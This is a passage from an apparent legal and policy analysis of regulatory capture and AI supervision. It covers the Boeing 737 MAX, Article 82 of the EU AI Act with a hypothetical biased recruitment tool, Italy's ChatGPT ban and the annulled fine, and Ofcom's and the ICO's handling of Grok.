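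In *Public Procurement in Law and Practice*, Bosio, Djankov and colleagues (2022) offer a way to reconcile such results. They compared purchasing in 187 countries and found that stricter limits on officials' discretion were associated with better outcomes only where the public sector had low capacity. They argue that in countries with capable administrations, strict rules prevent good officials from turning down bad bidders.

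If this also holds for regulators, a capable supervisor can safely have more discretion than a weak one. That is far from certain, since buying a bridge is a different job from deciding what is unfair. Even if it does hold, it offers limited reassurance about AI, because a rich country with an excellent civil service may still have an AI supervisor that knows much less about a model than the company that built it.

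### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, approved Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. One of the planes crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on the two flights. Both times, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor.

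The FAA delegates much of its certification work to manufacturers because it has too few engineers to check every part of a new aircraft itself. Some Boeing employees checked Boeing's aircraft on the FAA's behalf. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, attributes the FAA's "grossly insufficient oversight" to regulatory capture. The committee's Republicans called the report partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

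The case easily meets the first part of Carpenter and Moss's standard. Before the FAA let the aircraft carry passengers, the public interest required it to understand software that could push the aircraft's nose down.

*Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes*, a report by the Transportation Department's inspector general, found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also found that Boeing's arrangements did not ensure that the employees who acted for the FAA were independent enough. These findings show bad oversight, but capture also requires a change in the industry's favour. The FAA made such a change in 2005. It had used private engineers for decades and had appointed them individually, but under the new system manufacturers chose and managed them.

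Nobody can say with confidence how much of that change would have happened without the industry. Manufacturers plainly wanted the new system, since an advisory committee that included them had recommended it. But it also suited the agency, which had too few engineers, and Congress supported delegation.

There is better evidence of what Boeing did about MCAS. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, the company admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA officials who decided how much training airline pilots would need. Boeing had a financial motive, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per plane if the 737 MAX required simulator training. A jury later acquitted the only pilot prosecutors charged.

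Deceiving a regulator is different from capturing it. The deception of the FAA's training experts is some evidence against complete capture, because nobody would have needed to mislead them if they had been willing to approve whatever Boeing wanted.

The FAA's response to the first crash looks more like capture. By December 2018 it had estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. However, officials may have believed that a warning to pilots would be enough in the meantime. The evidence as a whole supports weak capture through dependence on Boeing's information but does not clearly meet the full standard.

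The 737 MAX case offers little evidence that broad discretion was to blame. AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues* reports that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. The inspector general found that the FAA's guidance did not adequately cover new technology in existing aircraft models. The FAA therefore needed officials who would ask questions that the process did not require, but it had given away its own ability to check the answers.

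### How AI companies influence policy

Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy for a 2024 study of regulatory capture. Fifteen of the experts said companies influenced policy by setting the agenda, 13 mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, and 10 mentioned influence over academic research. Nine described companies' control of information, and seven thought officials deferred to the status of people in the industry. The experts mainly feared that capture would lead to weak regulation or none at all. The interviews are useful for knowing where to look for capture, but they record what experts believed and cannot show that any particular policy would have been different without the companies.

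Documents can come closer to meeting the third part of the standard. In 2023 *Time* magazine obtained a paper that OpenAI had sent to European officials the year before. In it, the company argued that a general-purpose model such as GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system under the proposed AI Act, while its chief executive was publicly calling for regulation. The final law does not treat such models as high-risk by default and has separate rules for them. OpenAI got something like what it sought, but several governments also wanted lighter rules, partly to help European AI companies, so the paper does not prove that OpenAI caused the outcome.

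Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 2,664 written comments on 40 American proposals and requests for information about AI. They found that businesses cited less evidence than other groups in comments of the same length. Universities, civil society organisations and government bodies cited more research and more law. If companies were using the process for information capture, one would expect them to supply the most technical evidence.

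This counts against one theory about how companies dominate AI policy but leaves others open. The study measured the evidence people supplied, not whether officials acted on it, and a company can influence an official in a meeting without citing anything. Tran and colleagues mention earlier research that found businesses had a disproportionate effect on final rules in other fields. They also had to leave out thousands of short comments, most from individuals.

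Technology companies and the groups whose income AI threatens both have an interest in steering an AI supervisor. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives the usual reasons for expecting capture by the technology industry, namely fast change, concentrated resources and officials who depend on companies for expertise. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that AI threatens the income of lawyers, media companies, health care providers and universities. If a supervisor has a broad duty to prevent harm, these groups could press it to keep out a product that would help the public. A bar association, for example, might call a cheap legal chatbot unsafe mainly because it undercuts lawyers' fees.

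### Borrowed staff and borrowed access

Governments that want to understand advanced AI have hired many of their experts from the companies that make it. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, became head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in early 2025 and joined Anthropic. In Britain, the AI Security Institute recruited senior staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

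Moves between regulators and the industries they oversee make capture possible, and Kwak's account suggests how it could happen without corruption. A supervisor who has worked at an AI laboratory and may want to return will probably find its staff more credible than a campaigner who has never trained a model. But the same supervisor can also tell when a safety test is badly designed. Carpenter and Moss discuss a telecommunications commissioner who joined a regulated company shortly after helping to decide matters in the industry's favour. They consider capture plausible in that case but far from proven.

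A ban on hiring from the industry would protect a supervisor's independence but make the supervisor rely more on the companies' explanations. A waiting period before staff can join a company they have supervised seems a better compromise, although it makes recruitment harder.

Dependence on companies for access is a more serious problem than career incentives. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested unreleased models because companies agreed to provide them, though no statute required them to. The institute therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, even if none ever threatens to withdraw a model. This does not show that it has softened a report. The FTC is less exposed to this pressure because it can legally compel companies to hand over documents.

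In regulatory capture, a supervisor's discretion matters less than where it gets its information. The FAA had detailed rules but let Boeing do much of the checking. An AI supervisor would have the same problem, even with very specific rules, if companies ran all the tests of their own compliance.

### Accusations against Ireland's data protection authority

Many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission leads most EU privacy cases against them. Critics have long accused it of being too lenient, and other authorities have overruled it several times. In 2021 the European Data Protection Board, on which all the EU's national authorities sit, made the commission reconsider a proposed fine of up to €50 million for WhatsApp, and the final fine was €225 million. The board later rejected the commission's view that Meta could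 rely on its contract with users to justify personalised advertising.

These are findings that the Irish authority had misread the law or set too low a penalty, not that a company had steered it. Irish officials may have disagreed with their colleagues in good faith, or been cautious because large companies nearly always appeal. The authority has also imposed very large fines, including one of €530 million on TikTok in 2025.

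Later that year the Irish government appointed Niamh Sweeney, who had worked on public policy for Facebook and WhatsApp, as one of the authority's three commissioners. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, complained to the European Commission, alleging that the appointment process did not adequately protect the authority's independence. Sweeney's career may make people trust the authority's decisions about Meta less, but proof of capture would have to come from the decisions and how the authority reached them.

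### Capture by companies and direction by governments

A regulator can also lose its independence to the government, which is a different problem from capture by companies and can happen without their involvement. In 2010 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Germany had broken EU law by placing the authorities that supervised private companies' use of data under state oversight. The court held that the mere risk of political influence was enough to endanger the authorities' independence. In 2014 it ruled against Hungary for ending its data protection commissioner's term early.

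American AI policy also has examples of political direction. The FTC reopened its order against Rytr under a White House plan, and the Commerce Department's 2026 export letter restricted Anthropic's models rather than favouring the company. Neither is capture on the available evidence, though the Rytr decision benefited a regulated firm. Calling that decision capture would require evidence that AI companies had obtained the White House's instruction and that the instruction was against the public interest. Carpenter and Moss think deregulation through elected politicians is less likely to meet their definition, because voters can approve or punish it.

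The two problems can overlap, since an industry that fails to persuade a regulator can turn to the politicians above it, as business groups did in Pertschuk's account of their lobbying Congress against the FTC. But they call for different protections. A fixed term makes it harder for a minister to dismiss a supervisor, but it does not make the supervisor less dependent on a company for its test results. Independence from politicians can even help the industry. Carpenter and Moss warn that firms can weaken regulation when an agency grows more independent of the legislature and less faithful to its statute. So even an AI supervisor that ministers cannot instruct needs someone outside the industry, such as a court or a parliamentary committee, to ask why it did not act against a company.

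## European powers over AI systems that obey the rules but still do harm

Article 82 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, explicitly lets supervisors issue a binding order about an AI system that meets every requirement of the Act but is still dangerous. They do not have to derive this power from a word such as "unfair" or "suitable". But Article 82 does not cover every such system, and at the moment it probably covers none.

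The EU's AI Act bans a few AI practices, requires some systems to disclose that they are AI, and sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. Some of these are safety components of regulated products such as medical devices. Others have sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing. Companies that make high-risk systems must manage foreseeable risks, check their data for bias, keep records and make human oversight possible. For most of the sensitive uses, the company itself certifies that it has done this. National market surveillance authorities, the same type of body that checks toys and machines, enforce most of the rules.

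### Article 82 step by step

A case begins with an ordinary investigation under Article 79, whose text ai-act-law.eu reproduces. It then goes through these steps:

1. The authority has sufficient reason to think that an AI system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. It evaluates whether the system meets all the Act's requirements. If the system fails, the authority orders the company to fix or withdraw it within 15 working days at most, and Article 82 plays no part.
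2. If the system passes but still worries the authority, it consults the national body that protects the right at stake, such as an equality body or a data protection authority.
3. The authority makes a formal finding. In the official text, the European Commission's *Article 82*, the condition is that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements but "nevertheless presents a risk". The risk can be to health, safety, fundamental rights or "other aspects of public interest protection".
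4. The authority orders the company to take all appropriate measures to remove the risk, and may set a deadline. The company must correct every copy of the system that it has made available in the EU.
5. The member state immediately informs the Commission and the other member states about the system, the risk and the order.
6. The Commission consults the member state and the company, decides whether the order was justified, and proposes other measures if necessary.

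When a system has broken the rules, the Commission reviews a national ban only if the Commission or another country's authority objects within three months. Under Article 82, which covers systems that obey the rules but still pose a risk, the Commission always carries out a review. This is sensible, because the national authority is relying on its own judgement rather than on a broken rule, and another institution should check that judgement. However, the Commission has no fixed deadline, and nothing in Article 82 suspends the authority's order during the review.

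The authority also cannot fine the company for what the system did before the order, because the company had complied with the Act. The FTC's original powers against unfair conduct had a similar limit.

### What the wording leaves open

The Act does not define "other aspects of public interest protection", and legal scholars disagree about what the phrase covers. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* describes two interpretations. Hartmann reads the phrase broadly because its wording is open. Djeffal thinks it covers only public interests that people's health, safety or fundamental rights depend on.

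The study agrees with Djeffal, relying on a traditional rule of interpretation under which a general phrase at the end of a list covers only things similar to those in the list. Under this reading, an authority could act to protect fair elections or the environment if it showed a specific link to health, safety or rights, but could not act merely to protect local shops from a competitor with better software. The US Supreme Court read "public interest" in much the same way in *NAACP v. FPC*.

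Article 79 partly supports the narrow interpretation. It defines a system that presents a risk only in terms of health, safety and fundamental rights, so an authority could not open an evaluation just because some other public interest was in danger. But the narrow interpretation makes the disputed phrase almost redundant, and legislatures do not usually include words for no reason.

It is also unclear how serious the risk must be. Under the EU's general law on market surveillance, cited in Bertelsmann Stiftung's study, a risk counts only if it goes beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's intended purpose. An authority can compare a tractor's accident rate with the cost of a warning, but there is no accepted rate at which a recruitment tool may treat people unfairly.

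### Access for rights bodies

An authority that usually checks machines may know little about discrimination. Article 77 of the EU's AI Act is meant to help by giving equality bodies, data protection authorities and others like them access to the records that companies keep under the Act. If the records do not show whether a high-risk system has violated someone's rights, these bodies can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test.

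*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, requires a rights body to request the records from the market surveillance authority, which obtains them from the company if necessary. The rights body could previously ask the company directly. The change gives companies a single point of contact, but it makes the rights body depend on how quickly another authority works. Rights bodies keep any power they have under other laws to question companies directly.

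The amendment also removed a limit on which AI systems' records rights bodies can see. The earlier wording covered only high-risk systems on the list of sensitive uses, which Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler (2025) regretted in *Article 77. Powers of authorities protecting fundamental rights*. Removing the limit may change little in practice, because the Act requires far fewer records for other systems.

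### Systems outside the high-risk category

Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act exempts a system with a use listed as high-risk from the high-risk duties if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The company makes this assessment itself. Under Article 80, an authority that doubts the assessment can investigate, reclassify the system as high-risk and order the company to comply. If the company misclassified the system to avoid its duties, it also faces a fine.

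Authorities can look for suspicious cases in an EU database, where companies must register the systems they have exempted. The Commission had proposed abolishing this registration. Parliament and the member states kept it but shortened the form, so a company no longer has to summarise its reasons for the exemption. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, says this weakens transparency. Authorities can still ask for the full assessment, but they will have less information to decide which companies to ask.

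Neither article covers a system whose use is not on the list. The Commission can add uses, and it must review the list every year (European Commission, 2025). An addition takes effect only if neither the European Parliament nor the Council of member states objects within three months, a period that either can extend by three more. The new use must also fall within one of eight existing areas, such as education or employment, and be at least as risky as the uses already listed.

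None of the eight areas covers companionship, so a text-based chatbot that pleads with a lonely man to stay is not high-risk, and the Commission could not change that by adding companion apps to the list. Authorities therefore cannot use Article 82 against the chatbot, however strong the evidence of harm. They would have to show that it broke the Act's ban on certain manipulative practices. Otherwise, Parliament and the Council would have to change the law, as they did in July 2026 to ban AI tools that make intimate images of people without their consent.

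### What Article 82 can do before December 2027

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. The European Union postponed them because technical standards were late and many countries had not set up their authorities in time. The main dates are now:

| Part of the Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Original bans on harmful practices | 2 February 2025 |
| Transparency duties; Articles 77, 79, 80 and 82 | 2 August 2026 |
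| High-risk rules for the listed sensitive uses | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 82* confirms the August 2026 date for that article. For well over a year, then, authorities have a power over compliant high-risk systems while there are hardly any high-risk duties to comply with.

One could argue that Article 82 is strongest during this period. Because the duties do not yet apply, every recruitment tool counts as compliant, and an authority could go straight to assessing whether a tool is dangerous. It could then order one company to take the precautions that the legislature had postponed for everyone.

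The amended Act makes this argument very hard to sustain. It postpones both the duties and the rules that define which systems are high-risk. Until December 2027, no recruitment tool is legally high-risk, and Article 82 applies only to high-risk systems. Article 80 has the same problem, because the exemption it polices is also postponed.

For high-risk systems already on the market when the new rules start, the Act will apply to operators only if they later change the design significantly. This exemption refers to the whole regulation except the banned practices, so it seems to cover Article 82. A company that launches a recruitment tool in November 2027 could keep selling the same version without ever facing an Article 82 order. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

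How much the exemption matters depends on how often companies redesign their products. Most AI companies update their systems frequently, so many will lose it quite soon. But a company with a profitable old tool will have a reason to leave its design alone, or to describe each change as minor.

In the meantime, an authority can enforce the bans and the transparency duties. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* lists both among the rules whose enforcement has formally begun. Equality and data protection law also still apply to recruitment tools.

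### A recruitment tool that screens out carers

Suppose that in March 2028 a company launches a tool that ranks applicants for office jobs. Employers who use it receive 10,000 applications in a year, half from women and half from men. The tool shortlists 20% of most groups but only 5% of people returning to work after caring for a child or a sick relative, because it marks down CVs with long gaps. There are 500 such applicants, of whom 400 are women. The tool shortlists 25 of the 500, although 100 would have been shortlisted at the usual 20% rate.

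The company checked for bias before the launch by comparing women with men. The tool shortlists 18.8% of women and 19.7% of men, and the company reasonably considered this difference too small to matter. It also found no problem with age or ethnic origin. Carers are a small part of the total, so their low success rate hardly affects the overall figure for women.

A carers' organisation complains to the market surveillance authority, which opens an evaluation and informs the equality body. The equality body asks for the company's test records and finds that nobody compared carers with other applicants. At its request, the authority has the tool rank 1,000 pairs of invented CVs, identical except that one in each pair has a three-year gap for family care. The tool shortlists 200 of the CVs without a gap and 50 of those with one.

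The authority must now decide whether the company really complied. The Act requires companies to manage the risks to fundamental rights that they can reasonably foresee. If the authority thinks the company should have foreseen the effect on carers, the tool does not comply, and the authority can use the ordinary procedure, which gives it clearer powers and allows for fines. Article 82 applies when the company did everything the Act required and the harm happened anyway. An authority can often choose between the two, and it may prefer to find a breach.

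If the authority finds no breach of the rules, it consults the equality body, whose advice is not binding, and then has to show that the tool presents an unacceptable risk to a fundamental right. Its best argument is indirect sex discrimination, because four out of five of the carers are women. A rejected woman might also be able to sue the employer under equality law, but her lawsuit would deal with only that employer. An order under Article 82 makes the company correct the tool for all its customers.

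The case would be harder if half of the carers were men. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights has an article protecting family and working life, but it mentions dismissal and leave, not recruitment. The authority might argue that society has an interest in carers being able to return to work. That could be enough under the broad interpretation of "other aspects of public interest protection", but under the narrow one the authority would still need a link to somebody's rights.

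The company can object at several points. Under EU market surveillance law, it normally has at least ten working days to comment before the authority issues the order. It could argue that people with long gaps need more training, or that a human recruiter makes the final choice. It can also challenge the order in a national court and put its case to the Commission during the review. If the Commission upholds the order, the company may be able to challenge that decision in the EU courts.

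The order should be no broader than needed to fix the problem. The authority could require the company to stop counting career breaks taken to care for someone against applicants, and to test how the tool ranks returning carers. Banning the tool would be hard to defend if removing one factor from the ranking solved the problem.

If the company had built the tool on its own general-purpose AI model, the Commission's AI Office would handle the case instead of a national authority. Since the July 2026 amendment, the Office has been the only supervisor for most such systems, and for AI systems built into very large online platforms. It has the same powers as a market surveillance authority, so it can presumably use Article 82. But the Commission would then be reviewing a decision by its own office, which largely removes the safeguard of a second opinion, and the company would have to rely on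 the EU courts.

The amendment also makes it harder for a national authority to raise the problem. An authority with good reason to suspect an infringement can formally ask the AI Office to assess a system, and the AI Office must respond within four months. If the system complies with the Act, the authority could still share its concerns but could not require a response.

### Safeguard clauses in product safety law

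The AI Act's phrase "other aspects of public interest protection" comes from model provisions that the EU adopted in 2008 for use in its product laws. One of these provisions deals with products that comply with the law but still present a risk. Article 82 closely follows its wording, mainly adding a reference to fundamental rights.

The 2008 model explicitly lets an authority require a company to withdraw or recall a compliant product, whereas Article 82 mentions only "appropriate measures". Article 82 also lacks a provision like the one in Article 80 that lets an authority impose a ban if the company does not act. If a company refused to comply, the authority would probably have to rely on its general powers under market surveillance law.

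Where a product law already has an equivalent procedure, an authority uses that instead of Article 82. Bertelsmann Stiftung's study gives machinery as an example and criticises the scope of this exception as unclear. The July 2026 amendment settled this for machinery by removing it from most of the AI Act, but the scope remains unclear for other products.

No one appears to have published a count of how often authorities have used these clauses against compliant products, so nobody can say from experience how Article 82 will work. Such uses are probably rare, because product laws often require a result, such as a machine that does not throw out parts while running, and a dangerous product has therefore usually broken the law. In 2012, for example, the Commission made member states ban certain metal flails for hand-held brush cutters after Sweden acted against one of them. The flails had failed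 the safety requirements, so this was an ordinary safeguard case.

The AI Act's high-risk duties are more about process. A company can competently assess risks, document its system and let people oversee it, as the Act requires, and still sell a tool that disadvantages carers. Authorities may therefore need Article 82 more often than they have needed its predecessors. They will also find it harder to use, because a biased ranking is much less obviously dangerous than a broken flail.

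### Are the authorities ready?

In many member states, the market surveillance authorities were not ready when the powers took effect. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) points out that national enforcement can begin only once a member state has set up these authorities. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* reports that only eight of the 27 national contact points the Act requires had been listed by March 2026. This is a rough measure, since a country may have chosen its authorities without listing a contact point, and others may have caught up since March.

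There seem to be no comparable staff figures across the EU. The amended Act requires the AI Office to have adequate resources, but only subject to the normal budget procedure, so it does not guarantee any particular number of staff.

The rights bodies may be in a weaker position. They vary widely between countries, and Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler note that some equality bodies lack the powers and resources to do their existing work. Article 77 does not give them a new mandate. Digital Austria's government guide *Artificial Intelligence* says a body qualifies only if national law already gives it powers to supervise or enforce fundamental rights. Cyprus named its data protection commissioner and its commissioner for administration and human rights, according to Mondaq's *EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024).

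Ireland's human rights and equality commission (IHREC) was concerned about whether such bodies could use what they received. In its *Letter to Department of Enterprise Tourism and Employment*, it asked for changes to draft EU guidance so that these bodies could promptly obtain and understand companies' records. It also wanted market surveillance authorities to involve people with expertise in fundamental rights.

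Even a well-funded equality body has to know about a possible problem before it can investigate. Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler point out that companies must report certain risks to the market surveillance authority but not to rights bodies. A rejected carer could complain, but she would know only that she had not got an interview, not how the tool had treated the other 499 applicants.

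## ChatGPT in Italy, Grok in Britain and Claude in the United States

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. The EU's AI Act was still a proposal, so the Garante used the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a 2016 privacy law that applies to a dentist's patient files as well as to a language model.

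British and American authorities also faced gaps in their legal powers in 2026. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, concluded that its statute did not let it investigate the company behind a chatbot that was making sexual images of real people. When the US Commerce Department wanted to control foreign access to two Claude models, it used a law on exports of goods and technology.

### Italy's emergency order

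The bug may also have exposed some subscribers' names, email addresses and the last four digits of their payment cards. The Garante opened an inquiry on its own initiative, but its order of 30 March covered much more than the leak. Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*, list four findings:

- OpenAI did not properly inform people that it was collecting and using their data.
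- It had no proper legal basis for using personal data to train its models.
- ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people.
- Nothing checked users' ages, although OpenAI's terms required them to be at least 13.

None of these findings relied on a rule about AI. The GDPR, for instance, requires personal data to be accurate, which is easy to apply to a wrong address in a credit file. The Garante applied it to sentences that a model generates anew for each user. It stretched the law further when it objected that young children might get answers unsuited to their development. That objection mainly concerns what a chatbot tells a child, while the GDPR mainly covers what a company does with the child's data. The Garante connected the two through the articles on children's consent and on designing products to protect data.

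The Garante could act fast because the GDPR lets an authority temporarily limit data processing before it has finished investigating. Its president signed the order alone, under an internal rule for urgent cases, and the full board ratified it on 8 April, after meeting OpenAI's managers by video. In its decision of 11 April, *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), the Garante ordered nine measures and promised to suspend the ban once OpenAI had taken the first seven, which were due by 30 April.

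OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had complied, and Fortune (2023) reported that ChatGPT was available in Italy again. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the later decision that imposed a fine, describes how the company responded to the main demands:

| What the Garante ordered | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Explain to users and non-users how it trains models on their data | Published a privacy policy on training |
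| Let people object to this use of their data | Added a form for European users and an opt-out from training |
| Correct false statements about people or, if that is impossible, delete the data | Accepted requests by form and email, and said it was still researching correction |
| Stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training | Relied on "legitimate interest" instead |
| Filter out minors by the age they declare | Blocked under-13s and asked those aged 13 to 17 to confirm a parent's consent |
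| Plan proper age verification, to start by 30 September | Chose an outside firm, Yoti, on 29 September |
| Run an information campaign agreed with the Garante | Began one without the Garante's agreement |

The authority obtained a lot in a short time under a law that does not mention chatbots. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), which is otherwise sceptical about the authorities' record, argues that none of it would have happened voluntarily. That is plausible for the opt-out, which OpenAI introduced between the ban and the deadline. The article also attributes the company's European presence partly to regulators, but this is less convincing because OpenAI incorporated its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the ban.

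The changes were also modest. "Legitimate interest" lets a company use data without consent if its reasons outweigh the effect on the people concerned, so OpenAI could keep training on a user's conversations until the user objected. The first age gate relied on users to enter their own year of birth, so a twelve-year-old could get past it by entering an earlier one.

OpenAI and the Garante disagreed about the information campaign. OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, gave an interview to *La Repubblica*, and the company bought space in that newspaper and in *La Stampa*. The Garante protested on 18 May that it had not agreed to any of this. OpenAI then offered messages on television and radio. The Garante, whose duty is to protect privacy, doubted that they would reach enough people and refused to let the company use its logo. The failed campaign later became one of the grounds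 for the fine.

### The fine and the Court of Rome

On 2 November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) lists the alleged breaches: failing to report the data leak to the Garante, having no legal basis for training, informing people poorly, lacking age verification and not running the earlier campaign properly. The Cross-Border Data Forum article describes the findings as hard to contest but questions the amount, which was close to the €20 million penalty for Clearview AI, a company notorious for mass facial recognition.

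OpenAI appealed on ten grounds. In March 2025 the Court of Rome suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount, which it did in May. On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the whole decision.

The court's decision did not clear OpenAI of wrongdoing. According to PPC Land (2026), the court's reasons, published on 28 May, show that Judge Damiana Colla examined only the first of the ten grounds, on jurisdiction. She did not decide whether OpenAI should have reported the leak, whether its training was lawful or whether the fine was proportionate.

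Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", if a company handles data across the EU and has its main or only establishment in one member state, that state's authority leads any case against it. A company without an EU establishment can face every national authority at once. OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, so the Garante had jurisdiction to intervene in March 2023.

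On 15 February 2024 the Irish Data Protection Commission recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's EU establishment. Italy's Garante had opened formal proceedings against OpenAI 20 days earlier. It sent Ireland the matters it considered unfinished and kept those it considered finished. It argued that opening an office after a breach had ended did not change which regulator could judge that breach.

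The judge disagreed, relying on a 2019 opinion from the European Data Protection Board. Under the opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead authority if the company acquires an EU establishment before a final decision. The Garante read the opinion as covering only continuing breaches, but the judge took its statement that the issue arises "mainly" with such breaches to mean that it can arise with others too. She also thought the Garante's approach would put things in the wrong order, because a court would have to examine a breach to find out who was allowed to examine it.

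A national authority can still take urgent provisional measures and handle some purely local cases, but the judge found that neither exception applied to a fine issued 19 months after the emergency order. Other European authorities had already passed their files on OpenAI to Ireland. She divided the legal costs between the parties because the questions were new.

In *Establish, Then Escape*, Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga criticise the judgment, which they think may have left no authority with jurisdiction. The judge explained why Italy lost jurisdiction, but not how Ireland could have gained it over conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish establishment. They worry that other companies could benefit. About a dozen European authorities are investigating DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company with no EU establishment. If DeepSeek opened one and had it recognised a month before the first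 fine, every pending case might collapse.

Their argument is strongest for the unreported leak. A second PPC Land article (2026) points out that the GDPR allows 72 hours to report a breach, so OpenAI had to report the leak before it had incorporated its Irish subsidiary. The training continued, so Ireland can more easily take over that part of the case, and ADVANT Nctm expects it to do so. The judge had a good reason to want a simple test, and it was awkward for the Garante to resist an opinion from a board on which it sits. But a single judge made this ruling at first instance, it can be appealed to Italy's Court of Cassation, and Christakis and Monga think the EU's Court of Justice should settle the point.

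The fine failed because the Garante was slow, so the judgment leaves open whether it stretched privacy law too far by applying it to a chatbot. Under the judge's test, the Garante could have kept the case by reaching a final decision before 15 February 2024, almost eleven months after the emergency order.

Quick provisional action has worked elsewhere too. In August 2024 the Irish authority asked the High Court in Dublin to stop X from training its Grok chatbot on European users' public posts, and X agreed to stop permanently the next month. But such settlements change one company's conduct without clarifying what the law requires of its competitors. When the Cross-Border Data Forum article appeared in March 2026, no other European authority had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch.

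### Why Ofcom could not investigate standalone Grok

Elon Musk's company xAI offers Grok both inside the social network X and as a separate service. In early January 2026, reports emerged that people were using the version on X to make and share sexual images of real people, including children. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act 2023 a week later. In an update on 3 February, Ofcom (2026) said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone service.

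The Act regulates three kinds of service: those where users can encounter each other's content, search services, and services that publish pornography. It does not cover a chatbot that talks to only one user at a time, does not search several websites or databases, and cannot produce pornography. Even when the Act covers a chatbot, an image that the chatbot makes without searching the internet is generally covered only if it is pornographic or if other users of the chatbot can see it.

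Suppose a man asks Grok on X to undress a female colleague in a photograph, and Grok posts the picture as a public reply. X must assess and reduce the risk of such images and take them down. If he makes the same picture in the standalone Grok app and keeps it on his phone, those duties do not apply. If the picture is pornographic, xAI must check users' ages, but this only keeps children from seeing it and does not protect the woman.

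Ofcom added that it could act only on harms covered by the Act, and that any change was a matter for the government and Parliament. It was still considering whether to investigate xAI over age checks.

Ofcom arguably read its powers too narrowly, and its own earlier statements are part of the evidence. In an open letter of November 2024, after reports of suicides linked to chatbots, it told companies that the Act covered apps where people create chatbots for others to use. It also said that any text, images or videos created by these "user chatbots" counted as user-generated content. Wiggin's *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots* (2026) says that Ofcom reminded providers that AI-generated content was highly likely to be covered. A company could reasonably have expected Ofcom to be more ambitious than it was in February 2026.

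But the letter was about chatbots that users make for each other, not a company's own chatbot answering one person. In *Grokking the Online Safety Act*, Rei-Anderson (2026) doubts that the letter was right even about those, because the Act defines user-generated content as something that other users may encounter. He thinks this is more than a loophole, because the Act was built to limit the spread of harmful material. Its risk assessments cover how quickly and widely content may travel, which makes little sense for a picture that stays in a private chat.

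Ofcom probably read the Act correctly. It could have argued from the Act's purpose that private chatbots were covered, as the British government did when the House of Lords held that the law on embryos covered cloned ones. But the embryo law was older than the cloning technique in dispute, while Parliament passed the Online Safety Act almost a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. That makes it harder to claim that legislators would have included private chatbots had they known about them. Ofcom would also have had to reconcile a broad reading with three fairly precise definitions, whereas the Garante could rely on principles such as accuracy and transparency.

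### The privacy inquiry and Parliament's response

On the same day as Ofcom's statement, Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), opened an investigation into X and xAI. It is examining whether they used personal data "lawfully, fairly and transparently" to develop and run Grok, and whether they built in safeguards against harmful images. These broad duties apply whether or not anyone shares a picture, so the ICO can investigate conduct that Ofcom cannot. Macfarlanes' *X marks the spot* (2026) calls this the more straightforward route. The ICO can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

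Privacy law also has a gap. It protects the real woman in the altered photograph because the photograph is her personal data, but it works poorly against sexual images of an invented child, which are illegal even when they contain no one's personal data.

Parliament had already addressed part of the problem with a 2025 law that, from 6 February 2026, made it a crime to create an intimate image of an adult without consent or to ask someone to create one. It is easier to use this law against the person who requests an image than against the company that sells the tool. On 16 February the prime minister promised to amend a bill already in the House of Lords so that the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content would cover all chatbot providers.

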